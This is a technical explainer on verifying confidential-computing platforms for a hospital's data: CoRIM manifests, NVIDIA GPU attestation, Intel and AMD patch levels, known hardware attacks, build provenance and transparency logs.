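CoRIM isn't a finished standard. The IETF working group issued its last call for comments on Birkholz and colleagues' draft in October 2025, and a reviewer of its operational aspects still found issues in January 2026. Version 11, published in July 2026, is 147 pages long and still marked as work in progress. Software for reading the format already exists, including the open-source verifier Veraison. However, the working group noted in August 2025 that nearly all the implementers had also helped write the draft, and that the "complex/tedious" specification would benefit from another implementation.

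The general format doesn't cover every chip's measurements, so manufacturers and others write profiles that add fields and comparison rules. A verifier that doesn't recognise a file's profile must reject the whole file, because it might otherwise compare a field incorrectly.

Glaze's draft profile for AMD covers the fields of an SEV-SNP report. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) adds numeric ranges, dates and sets for Intel's SGX and TDX. A manufacturer can use a set in a manifest to require that a digest be on a list, or to exclude known bad builds by requiring that it not be on one. Arm has draft profiles for PSA, its security framework for connected devices, and for CCA, its technology for confidential VMs.

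### How a verifier checks an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA publishes manifests for its GPUs, network cards and switches on one web service. According to the IETF working group's wiki, only the manifests for the ConnectX-7 network card used CoRIM as of April 2025. The others used SWID, an older XML format for identifying software.

The ConnectX-7 file also had problems. It didn't name a profile, and its triple identified the environment only as "NVIDIA", so a verifier had to work out the product from the file's identifier. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the file links to the signer's certificate and includes the certificate's hash. The verifier must still check that the certificate leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate, because a forger could link to their own certificate.

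A GPU needs two manifests, one for its driver and one for its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA's attestation software fetches both automatically. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows how to request them by hand, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result of each check. In outline, the verifier does the following:

1. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions. In a sample result from Intel (2026) for a Blackwell GPU, these are 590.48.01 and 97.00.D9.00.35.
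2. It requests the manifest for each version. The identifier for one older driver manifest is NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, where GH100 is the chip.
3. It checks that both files have the right format and that their versions match the GPU's.
4. It verifies the signatures and certificates, and asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. The request includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old "good" answer.
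5. It compares the GPU's signed measurements with the values in the manifests, index by index.

Each entry in a manifest has an index, a hash and a flag that marks it as active or inactive. Only active entries count, and the two manifests must not both have an active entry at the same index, because the verifier wouldn't know which one to use. An entry can also have several permitted alternatives. This example uses invented two-digit hashes:

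| Index | Driver manifest | VBIOS manifest | GPU's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Inactive | a1 | a1 | Match |
| 9 | 5c or 7e | Inactive | 7e | Match |
| 12 | d0 | Inactive | d3 | Mismatch |

The mismatch at index 12 makes the whole comparison fail. Alternative values let one manifest cover genuine GPUs that differ slightly, but the verifier checks each index separately, so it accepts any combination of them. Ten entries with two alternatives each would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including some that NVIDIA may never have seen on a real GPU.

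The hospital can run these checks on its own computers with Intel's local GPU verifier instead of sending the evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, but the verifier still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. The hospital could save copies of the manifests, but a saved certificate status would miss later revocations. NVIDIA also collects the IP addresses of those who use the service and the identity of the GPU.

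### What the driver manifest covers

Despite the name, a match against the "driver manifest" may not confirm the whole driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the GPU still passed the check against the manifest after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver.

A reply explained that the GPU contains small processors that run their own firmware. Some of this firmware is in the VBIOS, and the kernel driver loads the rest at startup. The GPU measures the firmware it runs and signs the result. The kernel driver runs on the server's main processor, so "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

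| Component | Where it runs | What the hospital should check |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | GPU | VBIOS manifest |
| Firmware loaded by the driver | GPU | Driver manifest |
| Kernel driver | Main processor, inside the VM | Measurement of the guest image |
| Inference server | Main processor, inside the VM | Measurement of the guest image, or the container's digest |

The kernel driver handles the keys for the encrypted connection to the GPU, so a modified driver could copy patient records before they reached the GPU. The attestation result could still show a genuine driver version and matching measurements.

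The hospital therefore has to make sure the guest image's measurement covers the kernel driver. Putting the driver on a dm-verity disk achieves this if the launch measurement covers the disk's root hash. If the VM downloads its driver after startup, neither the GPU manifest nor the launch measurement will reveal a modified driver.

### Certificates on hold

NVIDIA can withdraw a driver or VBIOS version by revoking its manifest's certificate. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked status means the version is no longer usable and the user must switch to another. NVIDIA has offered a revocation check for the H100's driver and VBIOS manifests since July 2023.

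NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential computing mode. One column gives the manifest's status, which can be CERTHOLD, meaning a certificate hold. In X.509, the usual certificate standard, a hold is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA's detailed results show a certificate on hold as "revoked", with the hold as the reason, and include a warning.

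The hospital should refuse a version on hold unless NVIDIA has explained the reason and the hospital has decided to accept the risk. It should still keep the version in its records, because NVIDIA may lift the hold.

A policy can miss a hold if it reads the wrong field. In version 2 of NVIDIA's result format, the field for a verified manifest signature is true only if the certificate status check also succeeded. Version 3 reports the certificate's status separately, so if the hospital moved to version 3 and kept a rule that read only the signature field, that rule might accept a manifest whose certificate NVIDIA had revoked.

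The matrix also helps because two good manifests don't guarantee that their versions work together. NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, a set of driver release notes, warns that the driver won't start on certain Hopper GPUs with a VBIOS older than 96.00.68.00. The hospital could approve both versions individually and still lose its service after the company installs the driver.

### Genuine GPUs with repaired memory

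A GPU can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 use HBM3, fast memory that sits in the same package as the processor and has many separate channels. To reduce customer returns, NVIDIA introduced a way to repair some of these GPUs when a memory channel was faulty. During the diagnostic tests that come before a return, the repair permanently turns off the faulty channel by programming fuses in the hardware. The GPU then works normally.

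The GPU's measurements cover its hardware configuration as well as its firmware, so the repair changed them. Drivers before r550.127.05 didn't recognise the new values as valid, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation with the same kind of measurement mismatch error that tampering would cause.

NVIDIA's advisory lists five affected drivers: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. The range in its title ends at 550.90.12, so anyone who read only the title could have missed 550.113. NVIDIA recommended upgrading to r550.127.05 or later, and described the failures as the result of an intentional hardware change and not a security vulnerability.

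A mismatch shows only that the reported value isn't among the permitted ones. Either the machine or the list may be wrong. Here the list was incomplete because it left out a state that NVIDIA had created. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* also mentions more ordinary causes, such as expired certificates and manifests that are unavailable, badly formed or missing fields.

Until customers can upgrade, NVIDIA suggests that they show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the failure has a known, harmless cause. But the advisory isn't enough to confirm this for a particular GPU, because it doesn't list which index changes after a repair or what the new value should be, and an attacker could blame a mismatch on repaired memory.

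The hospital should keep refusing the GPU and ask the company to install a corrected driver. If the GPU then passes, the repair was probably the cause. If it still fails, the company should use another GPU while NVIDIA investigates. Ignoring mismatches on Hopper GPUs would restore the service sooner, but would also let through the machines the check is meant to catch.

### Old manifests with valid signatures

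A manifest can also lead the verifier to accept a machine it should refuse. The signature shows that NVIDIA wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the version it describes is still safe. In April 2025, NVIDIA's service still offered the manifest for driver 535.104.05, although the company had already released the 550 series.

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in an old VBIOS. The card is outside the VM, so an attacker who controls the host may be able to install that version. The verifier reads the old version number from the GPU, downloads the old manifest, and finds that its signature is valid and every measurement matches. Unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate, this procedure would not stop the hospital from sending its records to the flawed GPU.

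Hardware can make such a downgrade harder, but the hospital shouldn't assume that it does. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading the firmware for its HGX Hopper server boards from version 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier, but that doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't do it.

The hospital therefore needs to set its own minimum driver and VBIOS versions in addition to checking the manifest. It should compare each part of a version number as a whole number. A program that compares versions as text would treat the newer driver, 550.127.05, as older than 550.90.12, because the character "1" comes before "9".

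CoRIM files can contain a minimum SVN, but a newer file with a higher minimum doesn't override an older one if the verifier has loaded both. Suppose a manufacturer's first manifest requires an SVN of at least 4, and a later one requires at least 6 because of a security flaw. A card that reports SVN 5 fails to match the new manifest but matches the old one, and under the draft's rules a single match is enough to confirm the measurement.

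Expiry dates help here, as they do for an auditor's signed list. The manufacturer can also mark the new module as a replacement for the old one, which the verifier must then disregard. But this works only if the verifier has received the new module, so the hospital should download manifests directly from the manufacturer and check regularly for replacements.

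## Judging whether a platform is sufficiently patched

The hospital also has to decide how high to set each minimum version. This matters most for the processor, because a flaw in its firmware can undermine every other check, and new flaws appear regularly. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these vulnerabilities included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

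Intel publishes data from which a verifier can work out a label for the whole platform, whereas AMD publishes minimum versions in separate bulletins, which the verifier has to combine.

### How a verifier arrives at Intel's status

Intel describes a platform's patch level as a TCB level, which *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* defines as an array of components with an SVN for each. For every type of processor, Intel signs a file called TCB info that lists these levels from newest to oldest. Each level has a status, a date and the advisories that apply to it.

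The verifier reads the platform's SVNs from its certificate and its evidence, then goes down the list. It stops at the first level where every SVN on the platform is at least as high as the listed one, and that level gives the status. Real levels have more than 16 components, but this invented example has three:

| Level | Microcode | Startup module | TDX module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 8 | 5 | 12 | UpToDate |
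| Second | 8 | 5 | 11 | OutOfDate |
| Oldest | 7 | 4 | 9 | OutOfDate |

A platform with SVNs 9, 5 and 11 fails the first level because its third SVN is below the required 12, even though its microcode is newer than Intel requires. It meets the second level, so its status is OutOfDate. A platform with SVNs 6, 5 and 12 meets none of the levels, so the verifier should refuse it.

### From UpToDate to Revoked

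Intel defines the first six of these statuses in the documentation for its own verification service. The seventh, Revoked, can also appear in TCB info.

| Status | What the host has to do | What the guest has to do |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Nothing | Nothing |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Nothing more | Include software protections against a known flaw |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Change a hardware setting | Nothing |
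| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Change a hardware setting | Include software protections |
| OutOfDate | Install the missing updates | Sometimes update its own software too |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | Install the updates and change a setting | Sometimes update its own software too |
| Revoked | Stop serving confidential workloads | Send no secrets to this platform |

A fully patched server may never reach UpToDate. For the SGX advisory INTEL-SA-00615, for example, Intel gives the status as SWHardeningNeeded, or ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded if hyper-threading is on. Hyper-threading lets one processor core run two programs at once, and a cloud provider may not want to turn it off.

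Intel's data can't show whether the guest contains the software protections. If the hospital accepts SWHardeningNeeded, someone has to confirm that the approved build includes them.

The work needed to clear an OutOfDate status also varies, and a cloud provider with thousands of servers can't do it all in a day. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the action required for each flaw on each processor. The host can replace the TDX module while VMs are running if its hypervisor supports this, and otherwise has to restart. Some microcode fixes count in attestation only after a BIOS update that contains them, and updating certain startup modules requires a BIOS update and a full power cycle.

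### Early and standard data

When Intel discloses flaws that require a new TCB level, it starts a *TCB recovery event* and publishes new TCB info. Verifiers that request "early" data get the new info immediately, while those that request "standard" data, or don't specify, get it 12 months later.

| Event | Early data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
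| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

On this schedule, a verifier using the default in early December 2026 still evaluated servers against event 20. A TDX server without the February fixes could be UpToDate for that verifier and OutOfDate for one using early data.

Each file contains a *tcbEvaluationDataNumber*, which rises with every event. A high number doesn't mean the server is well patched, because the number describes the data rather than the platform. A verifier can request the file with a particular number. This is useful if event 2 happens less than a year after event 1, when early data covers event 2 but standard data still predates event 1. A hospital that wants to enforce event 1 but give the cloud provider more time for event 2 can request the file with event 1's number, as Scott_R_Intel explains.

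The choice of data also affects the results for old processors. Intel doesn't assess processors for vulnerabilities after it stops servicing them. According to Intel, starting with the next recovery event, such a processor can't get a positive result, but only if it is evaluated with early data or the newest number. With older data, it may still appear current.

### The event of November 2024

Different versions of TCB info have long been valid at the same time. Beekman (2025), writing in *Act now* for the confidential computing vendor Fortanix, reports that they used to be at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months for the recovery event of March 2024 and to 12 months for the event of 12 November 2024.

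Intel numbers the November event 18. On fourth-generation Xeon servers, it called for a new TDX module, new microcode and a BIOS update. Suppose a cloud provider had installed everything for event 17 and nothing for event 18:

| Data the verifier uses | Server patched for event 17 | Server patched for event 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Number 17 | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| Number 18 | OutOfDate | UpToDate |

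Both files had valid signatures from Intel. Verifiers often get TCB info with the evidence or from a cache, which the cloud provider may run. The provider could therefore supply the older file for up to 12 months after attackers had learned of the flaws, and the server would still pass. Beekman says a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate couldn't tell the versions apart.

Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of the current evaluation numbers. To use it, the hospital's verifier should:

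1. Download the list from Intel, check its signature and make sure the list itself is recent.
2. Choose the oldest number that the hospital's patching policy allows.
3. Reject any TCB info with a lower number, even if its signature is valid.
4. Apply the same rule to the separate files that describe Intel's own enclaves and the TDX module.

A hospital that relies on an outside verification service needs to find out which data the service uses. Intel's own service applies each new level immediately, so it often returns OutOfDate just after an event.

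### AMD's four counters and four sets of values

AMD has four counters, one each for the boot loader, the TEE (the security processor's operating system), the SNP firmware and the microcode. Each counter needs its own minimum because it tracks fixes in a different program.

On the Milan and Genoa generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, the report packs all four counters into one 64-bit number, with the microcode in the most significant byte. Comparing the packed numbers directly would be a mistake, because a server with microcode 220 and SNP 10 would pass a minimum of microcode 219 and SNP 24 despite its old SNP firmware. Newer processors add a fifth counter and change the layout (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer*), so the verifier has to know the processor family before it reads the number.

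The report contains four complete sets of these counters:

| Set | What it describes | What can go wrong if the verifier ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The versions running now | The verifier may overlook an update that is still incomplete |
| Reported | The versions tied to the key that signed the report | Flawed old firmware could lie about the other three sets |
| Committed | The versions below which the platform refuses to roll back | The host could return to flawed firmware after the check |
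| Launch | The versions running when the VM was created | The VM may have started on flawed firmware |

The reported versions are the strongest evidence because AMD derives the signing key from them. Each chip has a secret root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the processor hashes it repeatedly, starting with s₂₅₅ as the root seed:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version 23 receives s₂₃. It can hash s₂₃ to get s₂₂, but it can't reverse the hash to get s₂₄. Old firmware therefore can't sign as a newer version, even if an attacker controls it completely. After an update, the new firmware can still sign as an older version, which is useful while AMD prepares certificates for the new keys.

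Red Hat's bug report *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* describes a test server whose reported SNP firmware version was still 23 just after an update to version 24. The tester referred to AMD bulletin SB-3019, about a flaw that lets a host administrator load malicious microcode and break a VM's protection. For Milan, AMD requires SNP version 24 and microcode version 219 (DB in hexadecimal).

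| Counter | Minimum | Current | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNP | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| Microcode | 219 | 213 | 213 |

A verifier that looked only at the current SNP version would have accepted this server, although it lacked the microcode that fixes the flaw.

The hospital should require the reported, committed and launch versions to meet its minimums. If only the launch versions are too low, the company can restart the VM on the updated platform.

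### The microcode minimums in SB-3027

AMD's bulletin SB-3027, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, covers a flaw that lets a malicious hypervisor corrupt part of a guest's processor state. AMD lists a different microcode minimum for each model:

| Processor | Minimum in hexadecimal | Minimum in decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | DE | 222 |
| Milan-X | 47 | 71 |
| Genoa | 56 | 86 |
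| Genoa-X | 51 | 81 |
| Bergamo | 1B | 27 |
| Turin | 51 | 81 |
| Turin Dense | 4E | 78 |

These numbers are the last byte of each model's microcode revision. AMD numbers each model's revisions separately, so Bergamo's lower number (27, compared with Genoa's 86) doesn't mean its microcode is older.

Suppose a cloud provider runs Genoa, Genoa-X and Bergamo servers, and the hospital wants one minimum for all of them. One Genoa server still has microcode 54, which was enough for SB-3019 but doesn't fix the newer flaw.

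| Single minimum (hexadecimal) | Genoa at 54, unpatched | Genoa-X at 51, patched | Bergamo at 1B, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 51 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| 56 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

No single number can serve as the patch threshold for every processor model, so the verifier has to identify the model first. The processor's family isn't specific enough, because AMD's identifiers for Genoa and Genoa-X, 0x00A10F11 and 0x00A10F12, differ only in the last digit, the stepping.

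It's also easy to enter the minimum in the wrong base. If someone types Genoa's hexadecimal 56 into a field that expects decimal, the verifier will accept the unpatched server, because its hexadecimal 54 is 84 in decimal.

The cloud microcode versions mentioned near the beginning, 219 and 220, probably came from Milan processors. Both would now be too old, since SB-3027 requires at least 222. AMD released the microcode in July 2025 and published the bulletin in January 2026, but didn't add the attestation values until 27 February. Until then, a customer had to work out the minimum from the full revision number.

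### Fixes that appear as a status bit

A version number can show that firmware is able to run a check, but not that the check ran and passed. AMD's bulletin SB-3015, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, concerns memory modules that misreport their size, which could let an attacker overwrite a guest's memory. AMD's fix checks for this problem and records the result in bit 5 of the attestation report's platform information. A 1 means the check has finished since the last reset and found no conflicting addresses.

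The hospital should require this bit as well as the minimum SNP version, which is 23 on Milan and 22 on Genoa. If the firmware is new enough but the bit is 0, the check hasn't finished or didn't succeed, and the hospital should refuse the server.

Bulletin SB-3033, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), is harder to turn into a rule. The flaw could let an attacker with physical access run their own code on AMD's security processor. The fix for Milan didn't change the boot loader counter, so a higher boot loader minimum can't separate patched servers from unpatched ones. AMD tells customers to check platform information bit 5, but SB-3015 uses the same bit. A Milan server with only the earlier fix may already set it, and the bulletin gives no way to tell that server from one with the newer fix. The hospital can ask the cloud provider which firmware package it has installed,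 but it would have to trust the answer without signed evidence.

Version 5 of AMD's report improves on this by listing the mitigations in place when the VM launched and those in place at present. According to Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, a verifier can use the two lists to distinguish a platform that has applied a particular fix from one that merely runs newer firmware.

### Accepting an out-of-date platform for a limited time

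Intel warns that enforcing a new TCB level immediately could shut out a large share of users whose platforms haven't been updated. If the hospital's staff need the model for urgent work, a short grace period may be safer for patients than an outage. But an attacker could copy records during that period, and unlike an outage, that can't be reversed.

Before accepting an out-of-date server, the hospital should read the advisories and find out:

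- *Whether the flaw affects this server.* Event 21 concerns only TDX, for example, so a service that uses only SGX isn't affected.
- *What an attacker could do.* A host can always stop a VM, so a flaw that only lets it crash the VM adds little risk. A flaw that exposes memory is a direct threat to the records.
- *Who could use the flaw.* The risk is higher if the cloud's ordinary administrators could exploit it through software, especially if attack code is public.
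- *Whether a fix exists for this model and what installing it involves.* The provider should give a date, and the delay should fit the work. Replacing a TDX module takes less time than updating the BIOS on every server.

General severity scores can mislead here. AMD's bulletin gives the flaw in SB-3027 a score of 3.2 out of 10, or "low", partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. In ordinary computing, someone with those rights already controls the machine. The hospital is using confidential computing to keep that person out, so it should disregard this part of the score.

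The list of advisories in a verifier's result may also be incomplete. Intel found that its verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module, although the status and date were correct. It fixed this in version 1.24 of its attestation software in late 2025. With an older version, a policy that accepts OutOfDate servers if every listed advisory is harmless could accept a server with a serious advisory that the library left out.

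A grace period is defensible if the flaw is hard to exploit against this service, the provider has committed to a date for the fix, and the hospital counts the period from public disclosure. The policy can enforce the deadline automatically. For a flaw like the one in SB-3019, which lets a host administrator break a VM's protection, the hospital should stop sending records until the provider has installed the fix.

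### Attacks that a patch level doesn't show

Patch levels cover only flaws that the manufacturer knows about and has decided to fix. *Mior* (September 2026) describes a software attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. AMD can respond to a software attack with new firmware and a higher minimum patch level, but until a verifier enforces that minimum, a vulnerable server looks no different from a safe one.

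An earlier fix can also be incomplete. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, uses gaps in the existing protections against a known family of flaws to extract data from SEV-SNP guests. A server that meets the minimum for the earlier flaws could therefore still leak guest data.

Manufacturers leave some physical attacks out of their threat model, the list of attacks a product should withstand. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), bulletin SB-3024, AMD acknowledges that someone with control of the host and physical access to the motherboard could compromise a guest. AMD plans no fix because the attack is outside its threat model. A verifier therefore cannot exclude servers with this weakness by requiring a minimum version. AMD did provide fixes for the physical attack in SB-3033, so flaws outside the threat model are sometimes fixed.

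DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, can interfere with confidential VMs on both AMD and Intel hardware, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* (2026). The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to the server to install a small device, whose parts cost $159. The most serious results were on Intel's TDX, including on a fully updated system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

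In TDX's default memory protection mode, the researchers switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored its original state, so its attestation showed nothing unusual. They also gave their own VM the launch measurement of a legitimate one, an attack that works even in TDX's stronger mode. The hospital could therefore check the measurement against a correct reference value and still send its records to the attacker's software.

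Physical attacks can also compromise the GPU's evidence. TEE.fail, an earlier attack on the same kind of memory, breaks GPU attestation, its researchers told SecurityWeek, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a confidential VM as its trust anchor.

AMD's design relies on whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. In a public cloud, this is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so the hospital has to trust the provider's physical security even though it doesn't trust the provider's software. The hospital can ask about things that won't appear in an attestation report, such as who has access to the racks, whether anyone works there alone and how the provider inspects new hardware.

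The most direct challenge to minimum versions came in May 2026, when Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC Milan processor using only software. Every signing key for the chip comes from this seed, so whoever has it can sign a valid report for any firmware version. If the hospital raises its minimum, the attacker can report a higher number.

AMD told the researchers that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. Updating the firmware fixes that vulnerability for an honest host. But a dishonest host can go back to old firmware, extract the seed and then produce reports that make the platform appear fully updated, even though AMD designed its versioned keys to expose this kind of rollback.

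Each seed belongs to one chip, but a policy that accepts any genuine AMD processor also accepts every Milan chip whose seed someone has extracted. The hospital could accept only particular chips, though this wouldn't help if the provider's own staff had extracted those chips' seeds.

If the hospital wants protection from the cloud provider, it should refuse Milan and ask the company to use a newer generation. The verifier should enforce this through the certificate chain, since AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family. It shouldn't rely on the model number in the report, which an attacker with the seed could change before signing.

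## Using public logs and signed build records

Most of the reference values the hospital has collected so far are signed, for example by Google on a launch endorsement or by NVIDIA on a manifest. Any of these signers could approve a special build for one customer, as Google could with its firmware.

Other customers are unlikely to notice a one-off build. Under Google's procedure for TDX, for example, a verifier uses the measurement in its own machine's report to look up the endorsement, so other customers' verifiers would never request the endorsement for that build.

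Besides the signature, the hospital can ask for a record of the source code and build system used to produce the file, and for proof that the approved value is on a public list.

### Build provenance, field by field

Build provenance is a signed record of which source, builder and settings produced a file. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for securing software supply chains. An in-toto statement has a subject, which gives the file's name and hash, and a predicate, which contains claims about the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines a set of claims for builds.

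Suppose the company builds its VM image on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions and sends the hospital the provenance. Once the hospital's verifier has checked the signature, it can apply a rule to each field:

| Field | Contents | Rule in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Name and hash of the finished image | The hash must equal that of the file from which the hospital calculated the launch measurement |
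| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters | Accept only the expected type |
| `externalParameters` | Repository, branch or tag, and build script | Require the company's repository and a release tag, and refuse unfamiliar parameters |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The exact source commit, and often other inputs | Require the commit that the auditor read |
| `builder.id` | The build service | Require a service on a short list, and check that the record's signer may sign for it |

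If the policy checked only the repository, it would accept a build from any branch, including one that no reviewer had read.

SLSA's build levels describe how hard it is to forge the provenance record. Level 1 requires only that the record exists, so the company could write it by hand. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build scripts, so a malicious script can't sign a false record.

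Even at level 3, the hospital has to trust the build service's administrators. If the company runs the build service itself, the provenance is only the company's own statement. An attestable build reduces this problem because the hardware signs the provenance. But any kind of provenance can accurately describe malicious software. If the company commits code that copies patient records, the provenance will correctly name that commit.

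The policy also has to specify whose signature to accept. Sigstore, another open-source project, lets a build job sign without a long-lived key. The build service gives the job a token that identifies its repository and build script. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a new key. The job signs the provenance, submits the signature to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and discards the key.

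The hospital can then pin the identity in the certificate (one script in one repository) instead of a key. Someone who takes over the company's account on the build service can still sign as the company, but the signature will appear in Rekor, where the company may notice it.

### A log with four entries

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without detection. Most such logs arrange entries in a Merkle tree, the same structure that dm-verity uses for disk blocks. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that the tree can be used to prove that an entry is in the log and, separately, that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries.

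Suppose a log contains four releases of the company's image, with the hashes 12, 40, 73 and 08. This example reuses the invented hash function from the TDX registers, which adds 5 to a number and takes the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, 12 and 40 | 1240 + 5 = 1245 | **81** |
| Second pair, 73 and 08 | 7308 + 5 = 7313 | **38** |
| Root, from 81 and 38 | 8138 + 5 = 8143 | **92** |

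The operator signs the root, 92, along with the number of entries. To prove that the third release is in the log, it sends an *inclusion proof* consisting of 08 and 81. The hospital already has that release's hash, 73. It combines 73 with 08 to get 38, then 81 with 38 to get 92, which matches the signed root. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so a proof for a log with a million entries contains about 20.

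A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. When the log had only three releases, 73 had no partner, and the root came from 81 and 73: 8173 + 5 = 8178, remainder 30. Suppose the hospital saved that root. The operator now sends 81, 73 and 08, and the hospital makes two calculations:

- From 81 and 73 it gets 30, the old root.
- From 73 and 08 it gets 38, and from 81 and 38 it gets 92, the new root.

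Both calculations use the same 81 and 73, so the first three releases haven't changed. If the operator had replaced the second release with one whose hash is 41, the first pair would give 82. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, the operator couldn't find values that lead to both the old root and the root of the altered tree.

### Witnesses and the problem of two trees

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two trees. It shows the hospital a tree containing the special build and shows everyone else a tree without it, and each tree stays consistent with its own earlier versions. Apple's rules for logs of website certificates forbid operators from showing conflicting trees to different parties, but a customer who sees only one tree can't tell whether the operator has broken this rule.

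A witness is an independent party that stores the last log root it saw and signs a new root only if a valid consistency proof links the two. The client refuses any root that doesn't have enough witness signatures.

Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them are dishonest, and the client requires k signatures. The dishonest witnesses will sign both trees, but each honest one will sign only one. The operator can therefore collect at most 2f + (n − f) = n + f signatures, and it needs 2k to get both trees accepted. The client is safe if

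2k > n + f

With three witnesses and two required signatures, a single dishonest witness can defeat the check, since 4 isn't more than 3 + 1. Requiring four signatures out of five is safe with up to two dishonest witnesses, since 8 is more than 5 + 2. But if two of the five witnesses are offline, the client can't accept any new root.

Witnesses don't examine the software. That is the job of monitors, who read each new entry, obtain the release and look for problems.

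### What the client checks before it sends data

Before the hospital's client sends a patient record, it should:

1. Verify the machine's signed evidence and find its own fresh random number there.
2. Check an inclusion proof for each reported measurement, using a log key that is already in the client.
3. Check the witness signatures on the root, and a consistency proof from the last root it saved.
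4. Confirm that each entry comes from the right log and describes the right kind of software.
5. Refuse entries that have expired or that the operator has revoked.
6. Encrypt the record to a key named in the machine's evidence, so that no other machine can read it.

If any check fails, the client should send nothing.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries on Meta's confidential machines, initially lacked some of these checks. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit by the security company Trail of Bits before the launch. The WhatsApp client didn't check which log an entry came from, so a Meta engineer could have put a malicious image in an unmonitored test log and sent users' requests to it. The client also ignored an entry's age, so it would have accepted an old image with a known flaw. A separate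 check on data such as model files ran inside the VM, but the main service started even when the auditors made that check fail. Meta fixed all three problems.

The auditors also found that the log entry for a folder of model files covered the files' contents but not their names. Someone could therefore rename the files without changing the logged hash, and make the server treat a file that reviewers had ignored as a model and load it. Meta replied that it designed these files so they can't bring unmeasured code into the VM.

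### The logs of Apple, WhatsApp and Google

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Project Oak is Google's open-source software for confidential computing. These two and WhatsApp's service all use public logs, but they differ in how much outsiders can learn from them.

| Service | Contents of the log | Who can read the software | Who can monitor the log |
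|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all code on the servers | Anyone can get the binaries; Apple publishes some source code | Any researcher |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Hashes of binaries, models, prompts, revocation lists and host identities | Eligible researchers can get the binaries; models and prompts stay private | Anyone, through Cloudflare's interface |
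| Project Oak | Signed statements about released binaries | Anyone can read the source code | Anyone, through Rekor |

Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that a device will encrypt its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple publishes each production image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. It pays outside researchers for important findings, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple has released research tools and a virtual lab.

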